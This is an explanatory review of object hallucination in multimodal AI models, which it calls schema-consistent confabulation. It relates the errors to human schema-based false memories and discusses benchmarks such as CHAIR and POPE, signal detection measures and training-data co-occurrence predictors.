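# Schema-consistent confabulation in multimodal models, and why plausible errors resist correction

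## What is a schema-consistent confabulation?

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in images as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about scenes and documents, and describe surroundings to someone who cannot see them. Sometimes the answers include things that are not in the image. For example, a user asks for a description of a photograph that shows a dining table with a bowl and a vase on it but no chairs. The model replies that a wooden table stands in a bright room with chairs around it. This error is not random, because most dining tables have chairs, and chairs appear in most photographs of dining tables and most sentences about them.

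Psychologists use the word schema for stored knowledge of what a kind of scene usually contains and how its parts fit together. In the 1930s Frederic Bartlett brought the idea into the study of memory with experiments in which English readers retold an unfamiliar Chinook folk tale and changed its details towards what their own culture led them to expect. In the 1970s the computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the idea a form that a machine could use. His "frame" has slots, and a slot with no observed value takes a default one. The chair beside the table is such a default. Today's models have no explicit frames, only regularities learned in training, but their output can look as though a default had filled a slot. People similarly fill in expected details when they recall a familiar kind of room.

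Researchers in computer vision call the model's error object hallucination. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, use the term for descriptions containing objects that do not match the image or are missing from it, but not for wrong colours, counts or positions. Their definition includes implausible objects, so a giraffe beside the table would count just as the chair does. A schema-consistent confabulation is, more narrowly, a confident false report that the image contains something the scene would lead one to expect. Someone who reads the caption without seeing the photograph would probably question the giraffe but not the chair.

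### Why some authors prefer "confabulation"

The argument for the word "confabulation" comes from psychiatry, where a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences. They argue that confabulation fits better because it means producing incorrect details without recognising them as incorrect, under the influence of existing knowledge, expectations and context. The US standards agency NIST also adopted the term. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation among the risks of generative AI and extends it to outputs that diverge from the input, which covers describing a chair that is not in the image.

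Smith and colleagues were writing about text models, though, and a multimodal model does have something like a stimulus. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) call the errors of text-only models confabulations, but find "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognition systems that transcribe words nobody spoke, since those systems convert a signal into text. By the same reasoning, an image describer would hallucinate. The objection is fair, and definitions probably cannot settle it. "Hallucination" emphasizes the mismatch between report and input, while "confabulation" emphasizes that the false content comes from general knowledge, which is the interesting part of the chair example. Whether the model errs in processing the picture or in composing the sentence is an empirical question, and the choice of word should not prejudge it.

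"Confabulation" has other technical meanings, which conflict with each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for nearly the opposite case, an error that persists through any change short of retraining the model. A schema-consistent confabulation may behave either way, because it is defined by how well the false object fits the scene, not by how often the error recurs.

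Clinicians also classify confabulations. In 1987 Kopelman separated provoked confabulations, which patients produce when questions probe their memory, from spontaneous ones, which occur without such prompting. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, asked whether these are two disorders or two degrees of one. They studied 16 patients with severe amnesia and measured provoked confabulation by counting intrusions, the false words a patient produced while recalling a word list. They classed patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had at some point acted on an invented story, for example by packing a suitcase for an imagined speech to parliament. Talking about the speech was not enough. Six patients met this criterion, and either kind of confabulation could occur without the other. A 58-year-old woman who left a test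 session to look after her "little" children, who were in fact adults, made no intrusions, while a 42-year-old woman made 37 but never confabulated in conversation.

The same study fits poorly with the popular idea that confabulation comes from an urge to fill gaps. Schnider and colleagues asked about things that do not exist, with questions such as "Where is Premont?" and "What is a water-cove?", and the confabulating patients answered no more of them than the others did. Intrusions were, however, associated with better verbal learning and greater fluency. The researchers concluded that provoked confabulation is a side effect of a more productive search through a damaged memory, which retrieves more true items but also more false ones. Image captions involve a similar trade-off, because a description that names more objects has more chances to name a wrong one.

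The chair most resembles a plausible provoked confabulation. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* describes Schnider's later scheme, which separates "momentary" confabulations, plausible remarks prompted by conversation, from "fantastic" ones that nobody could believe. Moscovitch, in the chapter *Confabulation*, notes that patients' stories are coherent and commonplace about as often as they are bizarre, and that only the bizarre ones are easy to detect. Questioning can add to a plausible story. Henry, a patient described in *Stranger than Fiction*, had been married for 30 years but said it had been four months. When someone asked how he could then have four children, he replied that they were adopted.

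The term "spontaneous" doesn't fit well with a system that only answers prompts. *The Character of Confabulation* applies it to a small language model answering trivia questions. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, 29% of the answers were classified as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked ones. But the study identifies spontaneity by confidence and elaboration, which Schnider and colleagues deliberately left out of their definition.

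### How a model turns an image into text

Multimodal models commonly have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that carries information about that part of the picture. A small network, the projector, converts these vectors into the format a language model uses to represent words. The language model then produces an answer from the converted vectors and the user's text.

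LLaVA-1.5, an open model that hallucination researchers use a great deal, is a typical case. As *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes it, a two-layer projector links a 24-layer encoder called CLIP to a 32-layer language model, Vicuna-7B. The newer Qwen3-VL family keeps the plan. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its projector compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single unit, and further features from several depths of the encoder go directly into matching layers of the language model. Not every system works this way. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also describes designs that extract selected image information through learned queries, and others that mix image and text at many layers. In the projection design, however, the joining is strikingly plain: *A failure of Imagination* (2026),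 summarising the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, explains that the patch vectors simply enter the language model's context as the representation of any other token would. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

From that point the model works as a text model does. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the image vectors, the prompt and the words so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole description is the product of these steps:

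P(w₁, …, w_T | image, prompt) = ∏ₜ P(wₜ | image, prompt, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Suppose the text so far is "a wooden dining table surrounded by". "Chairs" is a very common continuation in the huge quantities of text the language model learned from before anyone attached an image encoder to it. The image vectors can lower the probability of "chairs", but they enter the same calculation as the words, and no separate step checks the chosen word against the picture. Without an image, the calculation would still produce a likely next word.

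An example from before the current generation of models shows how the preceding words can influence what a model says is in an image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph that a captioning model described as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. The researchers had trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The text model's top prediction for the last word was "fork".

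### Two ways to count false objects

Rohrbach and colleagues also devised the older of the two standard tests. CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, scores captions with two fractions:

CHAIRi = false object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one false object / all captions

If a model describes the chairless photograph as "a dining table with a bowl, a vase and chairs", one of the four objects it mentions is false, so CHAIRi for that caption is 0.25. CHAIRs counts the whole caption as a failure. If twenty of a hundred captions contain at least one false object, CHAIRs is 0.20, regardless of how many false objects each of the twenty contains.

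The test covers the 80 object types that annotators outlined in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A synonym list maps words onto those types, so that "player" counts as a person, and a special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The test counts an object as present if it appears in either the outlines or the captions that people wrote for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because the outlines mark dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, while human captions leave out much of what a picture shows. With either source alone, the test counted some objects that were in the picture as hallucinations.

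CHAIR does not penalise omissions. Rohrbach and colleagues justify this by arguing that a caption is a summary and that human judges mind a false object more than a missing one. But it lets the caption "a dining table" get a perfect score, and it makes results depend on how much a prompt encourages a model to write. The original LLaVA's CHAIRs was 32.7% when Li and colleagues asked for "a short caption" and 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description", which produced captions about 40% longer. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR, with a request for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens.

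Li and colleagues built their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), to escape this dependence on wording and length. It asks yes/no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They took 500 MSCOCO photographs, each with more than three annotated objects, and put six questions to each model about each photograph, three about objects that were there and three about objects that were not. They chose the absent objects in three ways:

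- random: any object not in the image;
- popular: the objects most frequent in the whole collection that this image lacks;
- adversarial: the objects that most often occur together with what the image does contain, but that it lacks.

For the table photograph, the adversarial setting is the one likely to include a question about a chair, so it comes closest to testing for schema-consistent errors. The 2023 models did worst in this setting.

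The two tests resemble two ways of testing human memory. CHAIR scores a kind of free recall, and a false object in a caption corresponds to an intrusion when a patient recalls a word list. POPE is a recognition test, in which the examiner supplies the item. The results can differ, since a model may answer "yes" when asked about a chair it would never have mentioned in a caption. Li and colleagues compared the results for two models and found close agreement. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and only 5 of them appeared in its captions. Its captions mentioned 1,034 objects, and it answered "yes" for 961 of them.

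### Prior and evidence

Why should an expected object be harder to rule out? Probability theory has a compact answer. Call the probability of a chair, given only that this is a dining scene, the prior. Convert it to odds, the chance of a chair divided by the chance of none. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the visual evidence would be with a chair present, divided by how probable it would be with no chair.

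If a chair has a prior probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) and the evidence counts ten to one against it (a likelihood ratio of 0.1), the posterior odds are 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. Evidence of the same strength against a giraffe with a prior of 0.01 lowers its odds from 1/99 to 1/990, a probability of about 0.001. The chair is then nearly 300 times as probable as the giraffe. Lowering the chair's probability to 0.01, the giraffe's prior, would require evidence that counts about 400 to one against the chair.

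This arithmetic is sound. A chair can be hidden behind a table or just outside the light, and an observer who ignored the prior would do worse on ordinary photographs. A probability of 0.29 does not by itself produce a false report, because a system that always gave the likelier answer would say there is no chair. The error can occur if the visual evidence is weaker than a clear view of an empty floor should provide, if the prior counts for more than it should, or if the system needs very little evidence to say "yes". It can also come from sampling, since a model that draws its answers in proportion to their probability would report the chair 29% of the time. The rule gives a standard for how far expectation should move an answer, whether or not a model carries out this calculation internally.

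### Sensitivity and criterion

For yes/no tests there is a way to separate how well a model tells present objects from absent ones and how readily it says "yes". It comes from signal detection theory, which treats each answer as a comparison between an amount of evidence and a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of present objects that get a "yes". The false-alarm rate F is the share of absent objects that get one. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. As Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, set out the standard formulas,

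d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the typical evidence for present objects and the typical evidence for absent ones, in units of their spread. When d′ is zero, the observer cannot tell present objects from absent ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the observer's threshold relative to the midpoint between those two typical values. The observer is cautious about saying "yes" when c is positive and readier to say it when c is negative.

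The POPE results show what a plain accuracy figure conceals. On the random questions the original LLaVA was right 54% of the time, barely better than a coin, while a rival called InstructBLIP reached 89%. LLaVA said "yes" to 99.8% of the present objects and, by the arithmetic of its overall "yes" rate, to about 91% of the absent ones. That gives a d′ of roughly 1.5 and a c of −2.1. For InstructBLIP the figures are about 2.5 and −0.3. So LLaVA was the less sensitive of the two, but far from blind to the difference; most of its poor score came from an extreme readiness to say "yes". (The estimate is rough, because a hit rate of 99.8% rests on three misses in 1,500 questions.)

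A low criterion can be sensible. When objects are present 80% of the time, an observer with a d′ of 2 is most accurate with a c of about −0.7. POPE removes this justification by making "no" the correct answer to half the questions and, in the adversarial setting, by asking about absent objects that would usually be there. A tendency to answer "yes" that improves accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore causes false alarms on POPE.

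A lower c for expected objects does not by itself show that a model applies a lower threshold to them, because c is measured from the midpoint between the average evidence for present and absent objects, and that midpoint can move. Suppose the average is 2 for present objects and 0 for absent ones, and the threshold is 1. H is then 0.84 and F is 0.16, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. If absent but expected objects instead produce apparent evidence averaging 1, and the threshold stays at 1, F rises to 0.5, d′ falls to 1, and c falls to −0.5 because the midpoint has moved from 1 to 1.5.

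## What do people falsely see and remember in familiar scenes?

Bartlett took the altered folk tales as evidence that people rebuild the past largely from general knowledge when they remember it. In *Remembering* (1932), he defined a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". The word "active" mattered to him because his participants worked to fit new material to what they already knew, usually without noticing. He called this "effort after meaning".

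Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, find two theories of recall in Bartlett's book. In the official one, a visit to an unfamiliar office slightly changes the visitor's general knowledge of offices and leaves no separate record. The visitor must later infer what was in the room, which explains how someone could recall a filing cabinet that was never there. But the theory also implies that nobody could remember that the typewriter was an Underwood or that one chair was plastic. People do remember such details, and Bartlett remarked on his own participants' "curious preservation of the trivial, the odd, the disconnected". To explain his data, he therefore used a second theory, in which a few specific memories survive and general knowledge supplies the rest. Almost all later schema theorists hold some version of it. This second theory is hard to dispute, but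 on its own it predicts little, because it doesn't specify how much of any given memory comes from each source.

### The office without books

The office comes from a 1981 experiment by William Brewer and James Treyens. They furnished a room as a graduate student's office, with a desk, chairs, a typewriter and a skull, but left out books. The experimenter asked students, one at a time, to wait there, supposedly while he checked on the previous participant. After 35 seconds he led the student to another room and asked, without warning, what had been in the office. Thirty students wrote down everything they could remember. Others drew the room, and a third group rated how sure they were of having seen each object on a list that mixed present and absent objects.

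Nine of the 30 written lists included books, though the room had none. On the recognition test, nearly all the absent objects that students felt sure they had seen were things that belong in an office, such as books and filing cabinets. Students also tended to correctly recall objects more often when other students had rated them as more likely to be in such a room or more noticeable. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, cite the study's finding that 90% of participants recalled the typewriter and 50% the skull.

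The 90% is ambiguous because a student who never noticed the typewriter could still have correctly inferred that there was one. Brewer and Treyens acknowledged that they could not distinguish such inferences from memories. They also used only one room, and 21 of the 30 lists did not mention books. So the experiment is better evidence for the direction of people's errors than for what causes them or how often they usually occur.

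### Does a familiar setting change what people see?

A student could have listed "books" for several reasons. The student may have glanced at a pile of papers and seen books, in which case the schema affected perception. Or the student may have recognised an ordinary office, never examined the shelves, and stored little more than the type of room, so the error began at encoding. Or the student may not have remembered whether there were books and guessed, at retrieval, that an office would have them. Brewer and Treyens listed five possibilities, from where people look to what they think is worth mentioning, but perception, encoding and guessing cover most of the later evidence.

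Some of the students in 1981 may have misperceived the office from the start. Steyvers and Hemmer asked people to name the objects in a photograph of the same office while they looked at it, so nobody had to rely on memory. Three people still named a book, which Steyvers and Hemmer attributed to things in the picture that resemble books.

In the early 1970s, Irving Biederman tested how setting affects object recognition by cutting photographs of scenes into pieces and rearranging them, leaving one object in its original place. People identified that object less accurately than in the intact photograph. In 1975, Stephen Palmer showed people a scene such as a kitchen counter and then flashed a single object. They identified a loaf of bread more often after the kitchen than after an unrelated scene or no scene. They did worst when the object didn't belong in the scene but was shaped like something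 that did, such as a mailbox shaped like a loaf. In 1982, Biederman and two colleagues named an object, flashed a drawing of a scene, marked a position in it, and asked people whether the named object had been there. People did better when the object suited the scene.

Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson (1998) argued that this last result was mostly response bias. Suppose the name is "fire hydrant" and the flash is too short to make out more than a street. A person who knows that streets have hydrants will lean towards "yes", which counts as a correct detection whenever a hydrant is there. More hits can then reflect a lower criterion, c, without any gain in sensitivity, d′. Hollingworth and Henderson first repeated the 1982 procedure and found the same advantage for objects that fit. The advantage disappeared when they changed the procedure to control for bias, and also in a final experiment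 that removed the bias by making people choose between two objects. In one version, where people got the object's name only after the scene, they were better at detecting objects that did not fit.

*The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* (Gong, Xuan and colleagues, 2017) reviews later experiments that favour facilitation. In one, people saw a colour picture for 80 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and had to name either the object or the background. They named a camel more accurately in a desert than in a place where camels do not live, and they named the desert more accurately with a camel in it. Naming leaves less room for bias than a yes/no question because nobody suggests the answer. It does not exclude bias, though, since someone who glimpses sand and a large four-legged shape could reasonably guess "camel".

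*Differential effects of contextual congruency on recognition and retrieval of perceptual details* (Suárez, Lara and Ciria, 2026) describes an electrical brain response, the N300, that is larger for untypical examples of a scene category than for typical ones. Researchers interpret it as a sign that the brain compares visual input with stored knowledge while it is still recognizing the scene. This is some support for the idea that the setting affects perception, but a larger response to a mismatch doesn't mean that people see an absent object.

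The dispute over whether context improves the detection of real hydrants matters less for false reports. Hollingworth and Henderson may well be right that context often does not help, but the response bias they identified also produces schema-consistent errors, since a person who says "yes" because streets have hydrants will sometimes say it about a street that has none. It remains open whether such people also have the impression of having seen a hydrant, and accuracy scores cannot show whether they do.

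### What people store about an expected object

People look less at objects that fit the scene. Gong and colleagues summarise eye-movement studies in which people looked at out-of-place objects sooner and for longer, though some experiments suggest that these objects hold attention only after the eye has landed on them. If viewers look only briefly at expected objects, they will also be slow to notice when one is missing.

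Gong and colleagues' own experiment is indirect evidence for this. Students saw two scenes for a second and a half and then, after a short interruption, saw the pair again. In half the trials, an object or a background had been replaced. Students detected 71% of the changes that turned an odd scene into a normal one, compared with 62% of those that left a normal scene normal. However, the replacements that preserved the scene's meaning swapped one car for another or one road for another, so the two pictures had more in common. A second experiment with scrambled images gave evidence against simple visual features as the explanation, but it could not separate the effect of the scene's meaning from that of the object's category.

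Suárez and colleagues tested how much detail people remember. They showed 104 participants 40 indoor scenes, each with an object that either suited the scene or did not. Participants later saw single objects and judged whether each was old, new, or similar to an old one. Recognition scores, which subtract false alarms from hits, were 0.870 for objects that had suited their scene and 0.806 for those that had not. But participants were no better at telling objects that had suited their scene from near-copies, scoring 0.552 for these and 0.547 for the others. A fitting scene therefore seems to help people remember what kind of object they saw, such as a lamp, but not which particular one.

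Even the recognition advantage could come partly from a greater readiness to call an object "old" if it suits a remembered room. The new objects in this test did not belong to either group, so the researchers subtracted the same false-alarm rate, about 2%, from both scores. The gap of 0.064 is therefore a difference in hits alone, and the researchers could not measure that readiness with this design.

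### Guessing, and something close to it

Yacoby, Greve and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem more directly in *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory*. In four experiments, 138 students viewed 200 scenes, each containing one object, such as a tennis ball or a bear on a tennis court, and rated how expected or surprising the object was. Later they saw the 200 objects again, mixed with 200 new ones, and answered "old", "new" or "don't know" for each. Every new object would have suited one of the scenes they had studied, so thinking of a matching scene didn't help them decide whether an object was old. In a second test, of source memory, they judged whether each old object had been expected or surprising when it first appeared.

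Recognition was best for highly expected objects, while source memory was best for both highly expected and highly surprising ones. In the first experiment, recognition fell from 73% for highly expected objects to 64% for highly surprising ones. In the same experiment's source test, people correctly classified 46% of the highly expected objects and 57% of the highly surprising ones, against 42% and 43% for the two moderate groups. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to separate memories from lucky guesses. Guesses made up an estimated 2% or less of the correct recognition answers and under 6% of the correct source answers.

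Plain guessing, then, doesn't explain why people recognize expected objects better. Yacoby and colleagues propose that a person who sees a piece of chalk thinks of things that go with chalk, arrives at a classroom, and so finds the memory of the classroom scene. This search works only for objects that fitted their scene, which would account for their advantage. It can also bring up associated things that were never in the scene, and Yacoby and colleagues expect these to feel like recollections too. The experiments did not observe the search itself, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, some intrusions are neither perceptions nor deliberate guesses. The student trying to remember the office would think of books during the search and be unable to tell that they came from it.

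Free recall should be more open to this process than recognition, since people have to produce the items themselves. Persaud, Macias and Bonawitz (2025), in *Expectation-\[in\]congruence differentially impacts recall and recognition of object features*, tested memory for the colours of familiar objects. In the first experiment, 48 students saw drawings of objects such as bananas in the usual yellow, an orangish yellow or an entirely wrong colour, and later picked the colour they remembered from a colour wheel. Suárez and colleagues summarise the experiments as showing that people recalled expected colours better than unexpected ones but recognised both about equally well. Guessing could also contribute, because someone who has forgotten the banana's colour and chooses yellow will be right whenever the banana was yellow.

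### How common are these errors in ordinary scenes?

Brewer and Treyens got their result by building an office unlike almost any real one. Steyvers and Hemmer object that removing the most expected object from a scene ensures that general knowledge will fail, which makes it look more harmful than it is. For comparison, they used unaltered photographs of kitchens, offices, dining rooms, hotel rooms and street scenes. They first asked people who had seen no pictures to name what they would expect in each kind of place. All 22 people asked about a hotel room named a television. Other participants studied some of the photographs for two or ten seconds and then recalled the contents.

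The researchers then scored the expectations as if they were memories of the photographs. The first object people named was in the picture 85% of the time, and after 16 guesses more than 55% of the answers were still correct. Someone can therefore seem to remember a particular kitchen fairly well without ever having seen it. Real memory improved accuracy, but by less than the researchers had expected.

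Among people who had seen the photographs, 9% of the reports of high-expectation objects were wrong, against 18% for low-expectation objects. Steyvers and Hemmer present this as counter to the office experiment, where errors favoured expected things. The two results are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because the first measures how often a report of an expected object is false, and the second measures how often people report an expected object when it is absent. An example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. Suppose 95 of 100 dining rooms have a tablecloth, and people report one in 80% of the rooms that have it and 20% of those that do not. That makes 76 true reports for every false one. Now suppose one kitchen in 100 contains a toy sailboat, and people report it 80% of the time when it is there and 1% of the time when it is not. Across the 100 kitchens, that gives 0.8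 true reports and about 1 false one. People in this example are 20 times as likely to report an absent tablecloth as an absent sailboat, but their reports of tablecloths are still far more likely to be true.

The photographs included one natural case of a missing expected object, a dining room without a tablecloth. Of the people who recalled that picture, 19% reported a tablecloth. Steyvers and Hemmer point out that this is lower than the 30% for books. However, the figure comes from one object in one picture, and their participants knew they were taking a memory test, while the students in the office did not.

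Drawings give stronger evidence that memory is accurate. In *Drawings of real-world scenes during free recall*, Bainbridge, Hall and Baker (2019) showed 30 people 30 scenes for ten seconds each, occupied them with number sequences for 11 minutes, and then asked them to draw as many scenes as they could, in as much detail as possible. On average, each person drew 12 scenes, with 151 correct objects in total. Online judges compared each drawing with its photograph and found only 1.83 added objects per person in the whole experiment, or 0.19 per image.

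The photographs lacked many objects that people expect in such scenes. Another 15 people, who had seen no pictures, drew scenes from category names such as "kitchen", and on average each of them drew 58 objects that were not in the study's photographs. The people drawing from memory therefore had many plausible objects to add, but they added almost none of them. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which people fill every gap with a default. The low rate may make memory look slightly more accurate than it is, since participants drew fewer than half of the scenes, presumably the ones they remembered best. The few additions were mostly ordinary things such as windows, buildings, trees and the sun. People who drew with the photograph in front of them also added objects, including a cactus in a desert, but at a third of the rate.

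When Kathy Pezdek and her colleagues repeated the office experiment in 1989 with eight fitting and eight unfitting objects in each room, people recalled and recognised the unfitting ones *better*. In Steyvers and Hemmer's unaltered scenes, people remembered both the most and least expected objects well, such as the stove that appeared in all five kitchens and the small wooden sailboat that appeared in one. A drawing study by Bainbridge, Kwok and Baker, *Disrupted object-scene semantics boost scene recall but diminish object recall*, found that people were more likely to recall a scene if it contained something out of place, such as a beach ball in a laboratory, but drew its objects in less detail. They also drew some odd objects in the wrong scenes. These errors are false reports too, but their content comes from something the person really saw. People looked longest at the odd objects, but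 looking time did not predict what they later recalled, so attention alone cannot explain why people remember surprising things.

### What predicts an intrusion

The first condition is a scene that lacks something people strongly expect. The number of things associated with the missing item also seems to matter. The extreme case is a word-list experiment that James Deese devised in 1959 and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived in 1995. People hear words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", which are all associated with "sleep", a word not on the list. In Roediger and McDermott's two experiments, they recalled the missing word 40% and 55% of the time. This is the same kind of error as remembering books that weren't in an office, but it occurs more often, perhaps because every word on the list is associated with the missing one, while much of an office has little to do with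 books.

Objects seen just before a scene can also influence what people mistake it for. Gagne and MacEvoy (2014), in *Do Simultaneously Viewed Objects Influence Scene Recognition Individually or as Groups?*, flashed two objects for 80 milliseconds, then a scene for another 80, and asked people to name the scene. People were less accurate when the objects did not belong in the scene. They made as many mistakes when a picture of a gym followed two beach objects as when it followed one beach object and a shopping cart, but two objects from the same place were more likely to lead them to name that place.

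The next factor is how much a person remembers of the actual scene. Suárez and colleagues cite research on memory for object positions in which expectations had most influence when specific memory was weak, and strong recollection could override them. Age differences fit this. In one condition of *Aging Weakens Memory for Schema-Deviant Objects and Decouples Gaze Sampling* (2026), older adults falsely remembered items that suited the scene at a rate of 0.14 and unsuitable items at a rate of 0.02. The difference between these rates, 0.12, is the expectation effect, which measures how much false reports favour plausible items. For young adults the rates were 0.04 and 0.00, and the difference was not statistically significant. Healthy young people who have just had a good look at a scene may show hardly any expectation effect.

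People with weak memories can still avoid false reports if they are free to stay silent. Yacoby and colleagues tested one group soon after study and another about 24 hours later. The delayed group recognized fewer old objects (50% versus 67%) and answered "don't know" to more of them (14% versus 4%), but the false-alarm rate for new objects was 6% in both groups. In Steyvers and Hemmer's experiment, people could stop whenever they liked. They stopped while about 90% of their answers were still correct, and the false items tended to come late in the list. Intrusions are therefore most likely when someone has run out of specific memories and keeps answering, and the intruding object is most likely to be one that much of the scene suggests.

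## Which model hallucinations can be predicted from training data?

A model's expectations about a scene come from its training images and texts, so anyone with access to that data could use at least three kinds of counts to measure how strongly one thing suggests another. The model may report a chair in the chairless dining room because chairs are common in photographs of every kind, because they are common in photographs of dining tables, or because "chairs" often follows the words "a wooden table surrounded by". Researchers tend to call all of this co-occurrence, but the three counts can lead to different predictions about which absent object a model will report.

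### Three predictors and a worked example

Suppose a training set has N images, of which n(o) contain object o, n(a) contain object a, and n(o, a) contain both. Then

frequency of o = n(o) / N

frequency of o given a = n(o, a) / n(a)

The frequency of chairs given a dining table is an estimate of the prior in Bayes' rule. It still favours things that are common everywhere, since people turn up in a great many photographs with or without a table. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, removes that advantage. It compares the number of images containing both objects with the number one would expect if the objects had nothing to do with each other:

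PMI(o, a) = log₂ [N × n(o, a) / (n(o) × n(a))]

A PMI of 0 means that the two appear together as often as chance would produce, and each further unit doubles that. Here are some invented counts for 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show a dining table:

| Object | Photographs with it | Photographs with it and a table | Frequency | Frequency given a table | PMI with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
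| person | 500 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| chair | 150 | 70 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 2.2 |
| fork | 40 | 32 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 3.0 |
| giraffe | 20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | −∞ |

For the chair, 1,000 × 70 / (150 × 100) is about 4.7, so a chair is nearly five times as likely when there is a table, and its PMI is log₂ 4.7, or about 2.2. If none of the four objects is in the picture, the likeliest false report is predicted to be the person by plain frequency, the chair by frequency given a table, and the fork by PMI. A benchmark with trick questions selected by PMI will therefore cover different objects from one that uses raw co-occurrence, as POPE's adversarial setting does.

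The predictor based on words is

text prior of w = P(w | prompt and words so far, with no image)

Researchers can't calculate the text prior by simple counting, because most sentence openings longer than a few words never occurred in the training text. They estimate it with a language model instead, so it measures what that model learned from the data, not the data directly.

### The early correlations

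Rohrbach and colleagues scored each object in a caption as 1 divided by its rank in the predictions of their text-only model. The false "fork" in the broccoli caption scores 1, while "spoon", the next on the text model's list, would have scored 1/2. The captioning models that hallucinated more made errors closer to the text model's predictions. The researchers also trained and tested captioners on a version of MSCOCO in which no pair of objects from the training captions appeared in the test captions. The share of captions with a false object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for one strong captioner and from 15.4% to 21.3% for a simpler one. It fell for another captioner, but that one used an object detector that had been trained on the test images. Unfamiliar combinations of objects seem to increase hallucination, although the two versions of the dataset also had different test images.

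In the examples in *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021), captioners of that period mentioned a surfboard, a frisbee, a beach umbrella and a kite that were not in the pictures. Retrained captioners dropped these objects and sometimes replaced a wrong object with the right one, such as a dog with a horse, but they kept the same verb.

Li and colleagues took the question to models built on large language models. Most of these models had learned to answer questions about images from example conversations based on MSCOCO, so the researchers expected MSCOCO's common objects and common pairs to reappear as errors. They measured this with a hit ratio:

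HR@k = average over images of (false objects among the top k types / all false objects)

The top k can be the most frequent object types in the whole collection or those that most often appear with a given object. Across four models, 42% to 55% of the false objects belonged to the ten most frequent types. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the false objects belonged to the ten types that most often appear with one. MSCOCO has 80 types, so if false objects were spread evenly across them, any ten types would account for 12.5%.

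The association is strong, but it doesn't separate overall frequency from co-occurrence as predictors. Common things such as people and chairs are likely to be on both lists, so a hallucinated chair beside a table counts as a hit for overall frequency and for co-occurrence with tables.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to score whole descriptions. For each false object i and every other object j in the same description, they computed

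|S(i) ∩ S(j)| / (|S(i)| + |S(j)|)

where S(o) is the set of descriptions in the data that mention o, and then added up the results. With the invented counts above, a false chair beside a table would contribute 70 / (150 + 100) = 0.28, a false fork 0.23 and a false person 0.10. The most any pair can contribute is 0.5. Descriptions with hallucinations had higher totals than descriptions without them, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. The sum runs over false objects only, so taken literally the formula gives zero to every accurate description, and it gives a high score to a description with many false objects even if each pairing is weak.

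Zhou and colleagues' other two findings don't have this problem. False objects tended to come late in a description, as false items did in the recall lists that Steyvers and Hemmer collected. The model also tended to give false objects a low probability. This counts slightly against the view that strong expectations cause the errors, because a strongly expected word should have a high probability. Perhaps the image often lowers the probability of an absent object, but not enough to keep it out of every description.

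The same researchers analysed a toy model that shows how evidence for one object could lead a model to report another. The toy model adds its evidence score for a table to its evidence score for a chair. If the table scores +2 and the chair −1, the total is +1 and the model reports a chair despite evidence against it. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, training on data in which the two objects appear together less often reduces errors about the chair.

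### Separating the scene, the words and the question

A hallucinated object could resemble what is in the picture, what the model has already written, or what was common in training. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, score each kind of resemblance separately. They represent words as vectors and take the hallucinated object's highest similarity to any word in a set, where identical words score 1. The first set contains the objects in the image, the second adds the objects already mentioned, and the third contains the few most frequent MSCOCO objects.

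For LLaVA, the average similarity was 0.38 to objects in the image, 0.41 with the earlier words included, and 0.50 to the three most frequent MSCOCO objects. For MiniGPT-4, the figures were 0.40, 0.45 and 0.47. Similarity to frequent objects was high largely because models reported those same objects. Including more than the top three objects changed the scores little for most models. Frequency therefore matters a good deal, and more for some models than for others. The earlier words seem to add little, and part of that increase is automatic, because adding words to a set can never lower its highest similarity.

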